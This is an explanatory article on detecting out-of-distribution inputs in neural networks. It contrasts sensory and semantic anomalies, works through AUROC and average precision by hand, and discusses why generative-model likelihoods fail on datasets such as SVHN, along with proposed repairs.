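# Low-Level Sensory and High-Level Semantic Anomalies in Deep Neural Networks, and the Detection of Out-of-Distribution Inputs

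## The two kinds of anomaly and the task of detecting them

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because a neural network that classifies images gives every image a label from a fixed list. A network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs will label a fox "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high probability. Engineers therefore add a detector to flag inputs that the network should not handle on its own. Data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and any other data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

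A sensory anomaly is an input that differs from the training data in low-level features such as pixels, edges or textures, for example because of a scratch, blur or sensor noise. A semantic anomaly differs in what it shows or means, most often because it contains an object of a class that was not in the training data. Suppose an animal shelter runs a cat-and-dog classifier on pictures from its entrance camera. If a sensor fault leaves grey stripes across a picture of a cat, that picture is a sensory anomaly. A clean photograph of a fox is a semantic anomaly.

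### From edges to objects

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. A filter computes a weighted sum at every position, so it responds strongly wherever a certain pattern occurs. The layer sets negative responses to zero and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps of responses, so it detects combinations of patterns over a wider area of the image. Finally, a function called softmax converts the last layer's outputs into one probability per class. Training adjusts the filters until the network predicts the right labels, so nobody has to design them by hand.

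Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, gave an early account of what the layers of a network respond to. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million labelled photographs. To recover the pixels behind a single response, they set the other responses in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole keyboards and whole dogs in varied poses. One filter in the fifth layer, however, responded to grass in the background of pictures whose foreground objects had little in common.

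They also shifted, scaled and rotated five images. Small transformations changed the first layer's responses drastically and the top layer's much less. This only hints that sensor faults might do the same, because the experiment didn't include noise or stripes.

Vision transformers, now in wide use, cut an image into square patches and exchange information between the patches at every layer. They show much the same order. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on 6,600 features labelled by hand, 200 for each layer of three such models. Most features in the early layers respond to colours and lines, and most in the late layers respond to object parts and objects. One feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. Another, a few layers up, responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.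 The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the gap between two objects. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, from colours and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes.

On this account, the stripes across the cat should register in the early layers as out-of-place edges. The fox's fur and outline should produce ordinary responses in those layers, with only the combination of ears, muzzle and tail registering as unfamiliar in later ones. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks separate the two cases this clearly.

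### What makes an input anomalous

The definition that later surveys took over comes from Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. An anomaly of any kind, for them, is an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. They put this in terms of probability. Let p⁺(x) be the density of normal data at the point x. The set of anomalies is then

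A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ },

where the threshold τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall into A.

This formula doesn't distinguish a striped cat from a fox, because both are improbable. The distinction comes from a hierarchy of features, which runs from edges and textures up to objects and scenes in images, and from characters and words up to topics in text. A texture defect in an image and a typo in a word are low-level anomalies. An object from outside the normal classes is a semantic anomaly, as is a review or news article posted in the wrong place. Ruff and colleagues assume that a hidden class y and other hidden variation z, such as the object's size or orientation, generate the data. The striped cat has a normal y and z, but its picture is improbable given those two, whereas the fox's y is itself abnormal. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) point out in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*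 that the two kinds can overlap with older categories of anomaly. One of those is the contextual anomaly, such as a speed of 120 km/h, which is ordinary for a car but abnormal for a bicycle.

A semantic anomaly can lie very close to normal data in raw pixels. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer in pixels to a dog than to other cats. For greyscale images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, the distance between two images can be measured by summing the squared differences over all pixels. If a stronger lamp brightens every pixel in a photograph of a cat by 0.2, the distance from the original is 10,000 × 0.2² = 400. If the lighting stays the same but a fox's head replaces the cat's, changing 500 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is 500 × 0.5² = 125. Stripes that change a fifth of the original's pixels by 0.5 give 2,000 × 0.5² = 500. Of the three changes,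 the fox's head produces the smallest distance.

Backgrounds make detection even harder. A photograph of a fox on the shelter's doormat has the same doormat, wall and daylight as thousands of training photographs, and these make up most of its pixels. To detect the fox, a detector needs features that give more weight to whiskers, pupils and the shape of the snout than to the doormat. Ruff and colleagues call extracting such features inherently difficult when the training data are unlabeled.

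A practical detector cannot use p⁺ directly, because p⁺ is unknown. Instead, it computes a substitute called the detector score, a single number S(x) for each input x, and compares it with a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines the rule as flagging x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and accepting it otherwise. S can be almost any function that tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the classifier's probability for its top class, with the sign reversed. The choice of λ determines how many false alarms the user accepts in order to miss fewer anomalies.

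### Shifts of a distribution

Much of the literature speaks of distribution shift where Ruff and colleagues speak of anomalies. Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), and the data that arrive later may follow another, P′(X, Y). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

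P(X) ≠ P′(X) and P(Y|X) = P′(Y|X).

In a low-level sensory anomaly, the inputs look different from the training data, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. One example is a dog that sits on grass in the training photographs and later appears in a raincoat against a dark background. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

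Semantic shift has no agreed formula. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), while Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in P(Y). Both definitions also cover changes that involve no new classes. If the shelter's intake goes from half cats to nine-tenths cats, P(Y) changes even though no new kind of animal has arrived; *Safety Assurance* calls this a label shift. If a newspaper moves stories about football clubs' finances from "sport" to "business", P(Y|X) changes for familiar texts, which is a concept shift. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents an OOD detector, restricts the change in P(Y) to the appearance of classes that the training data lacked. The arrival of foxes at the shelter is a semantic shift in this narrower sense.

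In their survey, Yang and colleagues define sensory anomaly detection as detecting covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y) does not, and semantic anomaly detection as detecting semantic shift. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep this pairing in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. It works well for classifying research fields, since it separates factory inspection from the search for new classes. But Yang and colleagues note that most methods for either task also work on the other, because images of new classes also change P(X).

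However, the pairing does not hold for individual images, because an anomaly is a property of one input and a shift is a property of a distribution. Either can occur without the other. If the shelter's sensor has always produced one striped picture in ten thousand, both in the training data and afterwards, a striped picture of a cat is still a sensory anomaly even though P(X) has not changed. If the shelter begins to take in more black cats than before, P(X) changes, but no one would call any of the photographs anomalous.

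How much of the image an anomaly affects also matters. A scratch may touch only a few hundred pixels out of a million and leave the picture's average brightness and contrast unchanged. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel, though a night photograph may contain no flaw. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats common sensory faults as deviations in the global statistics of the signal. This description fits blur and noise, which spread over the whole image, much better than it fits a small scratch. A detector that works well on darkened or blurred photographs may therefore still be poor at finding scratches.

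Whether an anomaly changes P(Y) also depends on which label Y stands for. A scratched bottle on an inspection line is still a bottle, so the scratch doesn't change P(Y) if Y is the type of object. It does if Y is "sound" or "defective", which is the label that matters for inspection.

### The task decides what counts as semantic

Suppose the shelter renamed its two classes "canines" and "felines" but kept the same training photographs. The fox is a canine, so it would now have a correct label. The same photograph of it would change from a semantic anomaly to an unusual-looking example of a known class.

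Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue the point with a bed in the middle of a kitchen. For a network that classifies scenes the picture is anomalous, because the arrangement of furniture is exactly what such a network has to judge. For a network that names the foreground object, a bed is a bed, and its surroundings should not disturb the answer. They conclude that OOD detection without a stated task is too broad to mean much: inputs vary in countless ways, and a user cares about only some of them. (A related case from industrial inspection, in which familiar parts appear in the wrong number, place or combination, goes by the name of logical anomaly.)

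The standard test sets bear this out. SVHN is a collection of house numbers cropped from photographs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, where the classifier recognizes ten kinds of animal and vehicle, SVHN images are plainly OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) uses the same images with a classifier of handwritten digits and treats them as in-distribution with a covariate shift, because they show the same digits with a different appearance.

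Models such as CLIP make the dependence on the task explicit. CLIP was trained on so many images and captions that its training data no longer mark a useful boundary, and it very likely has some representation of foxes. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an OOD input for these models as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names. If the user names "cat" and "dog", the fox is OOD. The striped cat is in-distribution under this definition, but researchers disagree about whether a detector should still flag it.

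### Two measures, worked by hand

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold for each, researchers mostly use AUROC and average precision. Here are seven photographs from the shelter in order of detector score, highest first. The detector in this test is meant to find foxes, so the striped cat counts as normal.

| Rank | Photograph | Score | Precision at each fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | striped cat | 0.95 | |
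| 2 | fox | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| 3 | fox | 0.70 | 2/3 |
| 4 | dog | 0.55 | |
| 5 | fox | 0.40 | 3/5 |
| 6 | cat | 0.30 | |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | |

With a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags two of the three foxes and raises one false alarm, on the striped cat. When the threshold is lowered to 0.35, it also flags the third fox but raises a second false alarm.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. With three foxes as the anomalies and four other animals as the normal inputs, there are twelve pairs to compare. The foxes at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than three of the other animals, and the fox at 0.40 scores higher than two. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 8 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

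We compute average precision by going down the list from the top. At each point, precision is the share of foxes among the photographs so far, and recall is the share of all foxes found so far. Each time recall rises, we multiply the precision by the size of the rise, which here is always a third, and add up the results. This gives (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or 59%. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of anomalies in the test, which here is 3/7, or 43%.

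Now suppose the same seven scores come from a test that counts the striped cat as an anomaly. There are four anomalies and three normal pictures, which again make 12 pairs, and 11 of them are in the right order. AUROC rises from 67% to 92%, and average precision from 59% to 95%. The detector is unchanged, so the increases come entirely from someone's decision that it should find stripes.

AUROC and average precision diverge when anomalies are rare. If the original test contained ten copies of each normal photograph, with unchanged scores, AUROC would stay at 67% but average precision would fall from 59% to 13%. Ahmed and Courville report only average precision because normal images far outnumber anomalies in their tests, and they think AUROC makes detectors look too good in that case. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute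 the general rule behind that choice. They prove that correcting any pair of neighbours ranked in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, improves more when the pair is near the top of the ranking.

The shelter's list has two such pairs: the striped cat and the fox just below it, and the dog at rank 4 and the fox at rank 5. Swapping either pair raises AUROC to 75%, but average precision goes to 76% with the swap at the top and only to 64% with the one further down. McDermott and colleagues infer that the choice of measure should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is, regardless of how rare anomalies are. Average precision suits a user for whom false alarms are especially harmful. If missing an anomaly is worse, they want a measure that gives more weight to the anomalies with low scores.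 This is a problem for Ahmed and Courville, who say that they care more about finding rare anomalies than about avoiding false alarms.

Average precision also depends on which class one treats as the target. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if one looks for normal inputs instead of anomalies and reverses the scores. The same switch changes the average precision for the shelter's original list to 83%. Published average precision figures are comparable only when they use the same target class, and even successive versions of the OpenOOD benchmark differ on this.

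### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Detectors do much better on some OOD inputs than on others, so benchmarks divide their test sets into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang et al., 2022) describes near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift.

The usual training set for such tests is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which also contains photographs of objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures and scenes. Even the near-OOD sets only approximate a purely semantic shift. Ahmed and Courville had already warned that every dataset carries traces of how it was collected,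 and that Tiny ImageNet shares dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10. For *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images.

The distinction is weaker still for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to call other classes near or far by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD data are therefore harder than far-OOD data partly by construction for ImageNet, whereas for CIFAR-10 this is a finding.

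The gap persists in recent work. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports AUROC for a CLIP-based detector. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the detector reaches 91.81% against CIFAR-100 and 100.00% against MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, it reaches 84.19% against CIFAR-10 and 99.97% against MNIST. It therefore scores the out-of-distribution CIFAR image as less anomalous than the in-distribution one in about 8 of every 100 random pairs in the first case and about 16 in the second. MNIST's white digits on black differ from CIFAR photographs in colour, background and edges as well as in content, so a score of 100.00% does not show which of these differences the detector used.

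## Models of pixel probability and the dominance of low-level statistics

If an anomaly is an input with a low density p⁺(x), the most direct way to find one is to estimate the density and flag images where it is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this method, which needs no class labels, in 1994. For years nobody could fit a good enough density to images. Neural networks could by 2018, but some of them assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. The method had looked safe because a density must integrate to one, so a model that puts more density on photographs of cats and dogs has less left for everything else.

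### How a flow computes a likelihood

A generative model describes how data are distributed, and the likelihood of an image is the density that the model assigns to it. Normalizing flows are generative models that give this likelihood exactly. A flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function f, which turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f until the transformed training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution p_z, in which the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-likelihood:

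log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The term log p_z(f(x)) measures how probable the transformed image is under the Gaussian. The volume term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles a single number, an interval of length 1 becomes length 2, so the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at 2x, and the volume term is log 2. Without this term, f could raise every likelihood by squeezing all images towards z = 0, where the Gaussian density is highest.

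Flows such as RealNVP and Glow build f from coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some of the pixel values, x_id, unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

y = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

A small network computes the shift t and the log-scale s from the unchanged values. The layer is easy to invert because its output still contains the unchanged values, from which the network can recompute t and s. Its volume term is the sum of the values of s.

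Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. For comparison, each uncompressed value takes up 8 bits.

### House numbers more probable than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept nearly all the house numbers, and most of the images it flagged would be ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

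The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. One trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, failed in the same way, as did the variational autoencoder. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have closed the gap either, because it was present throughout.

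Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow. If the shelter's camera broke and sent uniformly grey frames, a likelihood detector would probably accept them more readily than pictures of cats.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because it was much higher for the house-number images than for CIFAR-10, while the Gaussian term was slightly lower. They therefore trained a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, but it still assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10.

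The simplest possible flow, f(x) = x, shows how a model can assign higher density to out-of-distribution data than to data that match it. This model is a standard Gaussian on 3,072 values, and the log-density of a single value v is −½ log 2π − v²/2, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For data that match the model, v² averages 1, so the second term averages −0.5. For data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, v² averages 0.25, so the second term averages −0.125. The log-density of these data is therefore higher by an average of 0.375 nats per value, or 1,152 nats per image.

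For a more general model, Nalisnick and colleagues expand the log-likelihood to second order around a mean x₀ that both datasets share. With p* for the training distribution, q for the other one, and Σ for their covariances, they get

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p\*) }.

Near a peak of the density the second derivatives are negative, so a q with smaller variance makes the expression positive. The house-number images in SVHN have smaller variance than the images in CIFAR-10. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a flow with constant volume, the expression is therefore positive for SVHN at practically any setting of the network's weights.

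This is a rough approximation, and the calculation doesn't cover flows whose volume term varies, but an experiment supports the approximation. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance by moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images both rose.

The Gaussian example also suggests a remedy, the typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are too far from the average in either direction. The model's density is highest at the centre, but its samples almost never fall there. In 3,072 dimensions they lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away, where the density is lower but the volume is far greater. Their log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so an image that scores 1,152 nats above the average is as abnormal as one that scores 1,152 nats below it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving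 Maps* (2025) reports significant gains with such a test on house numbers and two kinds of artificial image, all of which differ plainly from photographs of objects.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a typicality test cannot separate anomalies from normal images if both have the same distribution of likelihoods. This is close to what happens with CIFAR-100, whose photographs show different objects from those in CIFAR-10 but in much the same style. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report in *DUO* that a typicality test has an AUROC of 71.4% on house numbers but only 55.8% on CIFAR-100.

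### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers to find out what a flow learns about images, which the variance argument doesn't explain. A large scale s raises the volume term but also magnifies whatever remains of the pixel after the shift, so the likelihood is high when the network can accurately predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones.

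If the predictions leave errors with standard deviation σ, the best scale is exp(s) = 1/σ, which rescales the errors to unit size and makes the volume term −log σ per value. Halving the errors therefore adds log 2, or one bit, per value. Errors half as large on SVHN's house numbers as on CIFAR-10 would roughly account for the gap of 1.075 bits between the two datasets.

In standard flows the changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every changed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Predicting a changed pixel takes little knowledge of what the image shows, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing easily predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits. The values of s were largest in backgrounds and big patches of one colour, where a pixel almost certainly matches its neighbours.

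They then changed the pattern so that each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer did this badly, but later layers did it almost perfectly, even for digits. No network trained on clothing could work out the top of a digit from its bottom alone. The later layers succeeded because the first layer encodes information about the top half in its output for the bottom half, and the next layer uses it.

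Two modifications made these shortcuts harder to use. One sends information about each part of the image through three layers before it can return to the same part. With this change, clothing had a higher average likelihood than digits, but portraits still had a slightly lower likelihood than house numbers. The other modification adds a narrow bottleneck to the small networks inside the coupling layers. With bottlenecks of 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on clothing gave digits much lower likelihoods than clothing, but a flow trained on portraits still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than portraits.

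Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that a good fit to the training data does not determine the likelihoods a model gives to other images. Given any bounded density and any finite set of other images, one can construct a second density that agrees with the first on every training image, and so fits the training data equally well, but is arbitrarily high on the others. The construction moves probability away from regions that contain no training images. Which density a network learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows have the capacity to give other images low likelihoods by training them to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and SVHN low ones.

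### How little the training set matters

If flows mostly learn that neighbouring pixels are alike, flows trained on different photographs should rank images in nearly the same order. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, using Glow flows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the varied 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The rank correlation between the likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair of flows, including the pair trained on house numbers (SVHN) and on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

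Much simpler models also come close to that order. Schirrmeister and colleagues took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how often each difference occurs, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. These sums had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods of full flows. For small flows that covered only patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlation was above 0.95.

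Schirrmeister and colleagues separated low-level statistics from content with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and so the balance between fine detail and smooth areas. The phases give the positions of the waves, which largely determine where outlines fall. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihoods of images that shared its amplitudes and below 0.05 with those of images that shared its phases. This is the most direct evidence that recognisable content has little effect on the likelihood.

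The convolutional design is part of the cause, because its small filters favour local patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues took a flow trained on clothing images and replaced its convolutions with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The new flow modelled clothing worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but detected digits far better, with AUROC rising from 15% to 81%. They report this comparison only for small greyscale images, so it doesn't show that the same change would work on photographs.

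Glow also offers a way to look inside a single likelihood. It processes an image at three scales, with grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 positions, and sets aside part of z at each scale. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum of three contributions:

log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

Each contribution c contains the Gaussian term and the volume term for its scale, and the two finer scales dominate the sum. Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the coarsest part of z between a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number and ran the flow backwards. The object in the resulting picture changed with the swapped part. The coarsest contribution, c₃, also depended much more on the training set. Its correlation between flows trained on different datasets averaged 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

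### Subtracting what all images have in common

These findings suggest two repairs. One uses c₃ alone as the detector score. The other subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that captures only general image statistics. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the subtraction by splitting the input into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which they assume to be independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Let p_in be the model of the training data and p_g the general model. If both describe the background equally well, p_in(x_B) and p_g(x_B) cancel, which leaves

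log p_in(x) − log p_g(x) ≈ log p_in(x_S) − log p_g(x_S).

A low value marks an anomaly. In a picture of a fox, a model of cats and dogs and a general model should give similar likelihoods to the doormat, wall and daylight. The model of cats and dogs should also have little or no advantage on the fox itself.

Ren and colleagues developed this method while working on DNA. They trained a model on short sequences from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is often a poor indicator of whether the class is new. For p_g, they trained the same kind of model on sequences with roughly 10 to 20% of the letters replaced at random, which destroys the patterns specific to each class but leaves the overall composition largely intact. Subtracting this model's log-likelihood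 from the original model's raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. On images, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the anomalies, the same method raised it from 9.5% to 93.1%. The method did need some stand-in anomalies, since they tuned the amount of random replacement for the image test on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second model. They first showed that likelihood follows visual complexity. Starting from random noise, they averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until only one flat colour was left, and the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 flow rose at each step. As a measure of complexity they took L(x), the size of the image file after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Their score is

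S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with −log₂ p(x) also in bits per dimension and high values marking anomalies. Suppose a flow needs 2.4 bits per value for a house number and 3.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while a compressor needs 2.5 and 4.5. By likelihood alone the photograph looks more anomalous. But S is −0.1 for the house number and −1.0 for the photograph, which is the right order. A compressor that needs L bits in total implicitly assigns the image a probability of 2^(−L), so S is again a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the general model.

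Schirrmeister and colleagues used a flow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images as p_g. They also tried the compression score, using PNG. The table gives their AUROC figures for Glow flows trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Anomalies | Raw likelihood | Minus PNG size | Last scale only | Ratio to general flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
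| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.8% |

The gains on house numbers are large, but they overstate what the repairs achieve. An AUROC of 8.8% means that the raw score separates the two datasets very well in the wrong direction, so reversing its sign would give 91.2%. Reversing the sign would also lower the AUROC for LSUN to 30.7%, so it isn't a general solution. For CIFAR-100, where the objects differ but the style of photograph doesn't, the raw likelihood barely separates the datasets in either direction. Even the best repair in the table ranks about one pair in three wrongly. When the two CIFAR sets exchange roles, the ratio improves AUROC only from 49.2% to 52.8%.

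Serrà and colleagues published a better figure for CIFAR-100, 73.6%, using another compressor, but they compared the anomalies with the flow's own training images. In that comparison, even held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not anomalies, reach 61.8%.

Subtraction can also worsen detection if the two models handle low-level statistics differently. When Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a flow on house numbers, raw likelihood detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 98.3%, and subtracting the PNG size lowered this to 74.4%. When they combined a CIFAR-10 flow with a general PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), AUROC on house numbers was 16.6%, compared with 93.9% for two matching flows.

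Outlier exposure, which uses extra images as stand-ins for anomalies during training, helped most with CIFAR-100. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a penalty whenever the CIFAR-10 flow assigned too high a likelihood, relative to the general flow, to images from 80 Million Tiny Images. This raised the ratio's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 66.8% to 84.5%. The extra images come from the same large collection as the CIFAR photographs, so they were unusually good stand-ins. A user with less idea of what the anomalies will look like can't count on the same gain.

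### Variational autoencoders with several levels

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into hidden numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the image from them. Its likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it, which is higher when reconstructions are accurate and the latent variables are probable under the model. In a hierarchical version, the lowest variables z₁ connect directly to the image, and higher ones up to z_L describe the variables beneath them.

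*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) found that a hierarchical VAE trained on images of clothing reconstructs handwritten digits surprisingly well. Its lowest-level latent variables encode edges and strokes, which digits and clothes share. These variables are also the most numerous, and the model's likelihood bound sums a term for each latent variable, so the few that describe content hardly affect the total.

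To give content more weight, Havtorn and colleagues compute the bound twice. The ordinary bound ℒ infers all latent variables from the image. The second bound, ℒ^(>k), infers only those above level k and has the model fill in the lower ones with values that usually go with them. The score is the difference:

LLR^(>k)(x) = ℒ(x) − ℒ^(>k)(x)

When the input is a shirt, the high-level variables are enough to recover a fairly similar shirt, so the two bounds stay close. When the input is a digit, they produce something like clothing, so the second bound drops sharply, and the large difference between the bounds indicates an anomaly. Unlike the ratio of Ren and colleagues, this method needs no second model, and the user doesn't have to guess which low-level statistics will interfere.

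The method penalises rare but normal details. In a model trained on celebrity portraits, reconstructions from higher and higher levels first turned sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them. A dog in a raincoat might get a high score for the same reason, even though it's still a dog.

### Flows built to detect sensory faults

If likelihoods respond mainly to low-level statistics, they might be better suited to finding sensory anomalies than new objects. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* develops this idea in a flow called CovariateFlow. It begins by defining the two shifts in terms of spatial frequency. A blurring filter l extracts the low-frequency part of an image, x_L = l(x), and subtraction gives the fine detail, x_H = x − x_L. With P for the training data and P̂ for the new data, the definitions are:

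- semantic shift: P(x_L) ≠ P̂(x_L), while P(x_H | x_L) ≈ P̂(x_H | x_L);
- covariate shift: P(x_L) ≈ P̂(x_L), while P(x_H | x_L) ≠ P̂(x_H | x_L).

Sensor noise fits the second definition well because it changes fine detail but not broad shapes. Other cases fit the definitions badly. Nightfall darkens the low frequencies, so it would count as a semantic shift even though the animals in the image are the same. The difference between a fox and a dog is semantic, yet it lies partly in whiskers and fur, which are fine detail. Even the paper's benchmark includes contrast changes as examples of covariate shift, although they affect low frequencies. The definitions are better understood as a method for building a detector of fine-grained faults.

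CovariateFlow estimates log p(x_H | x_L), the likelihood of the fine detail given the blurred image, so it doesn't have to model which objects occur. In the tests, the in-distribution images were clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The anomalies were the same kind of photograph altered by 19 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity.

Likelihood alone did poorly even at this task, with an average AUROC of 58.3% for CovariateFlow and 57.7% for an ordinary Glow flow. Both detect noise very well, because noise makes pixels hard to predict from their neighbours. But blur makes pixels easier to predict, so a blurred photograph gets a higher likelihood than a sharp one. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, where a smaller share of the corruptions are noise, the AUROC of CovariateFlow's likelihood fell to 25.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

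The paper therefore adds a second measurement, the length of the gradient ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, which indicates how fast the likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly. It tends to detect blur and colour changes but to miss noise. The combined score counts deviations of either quantity in either direction:

NSD(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + | ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ − μ_T | / σ_T

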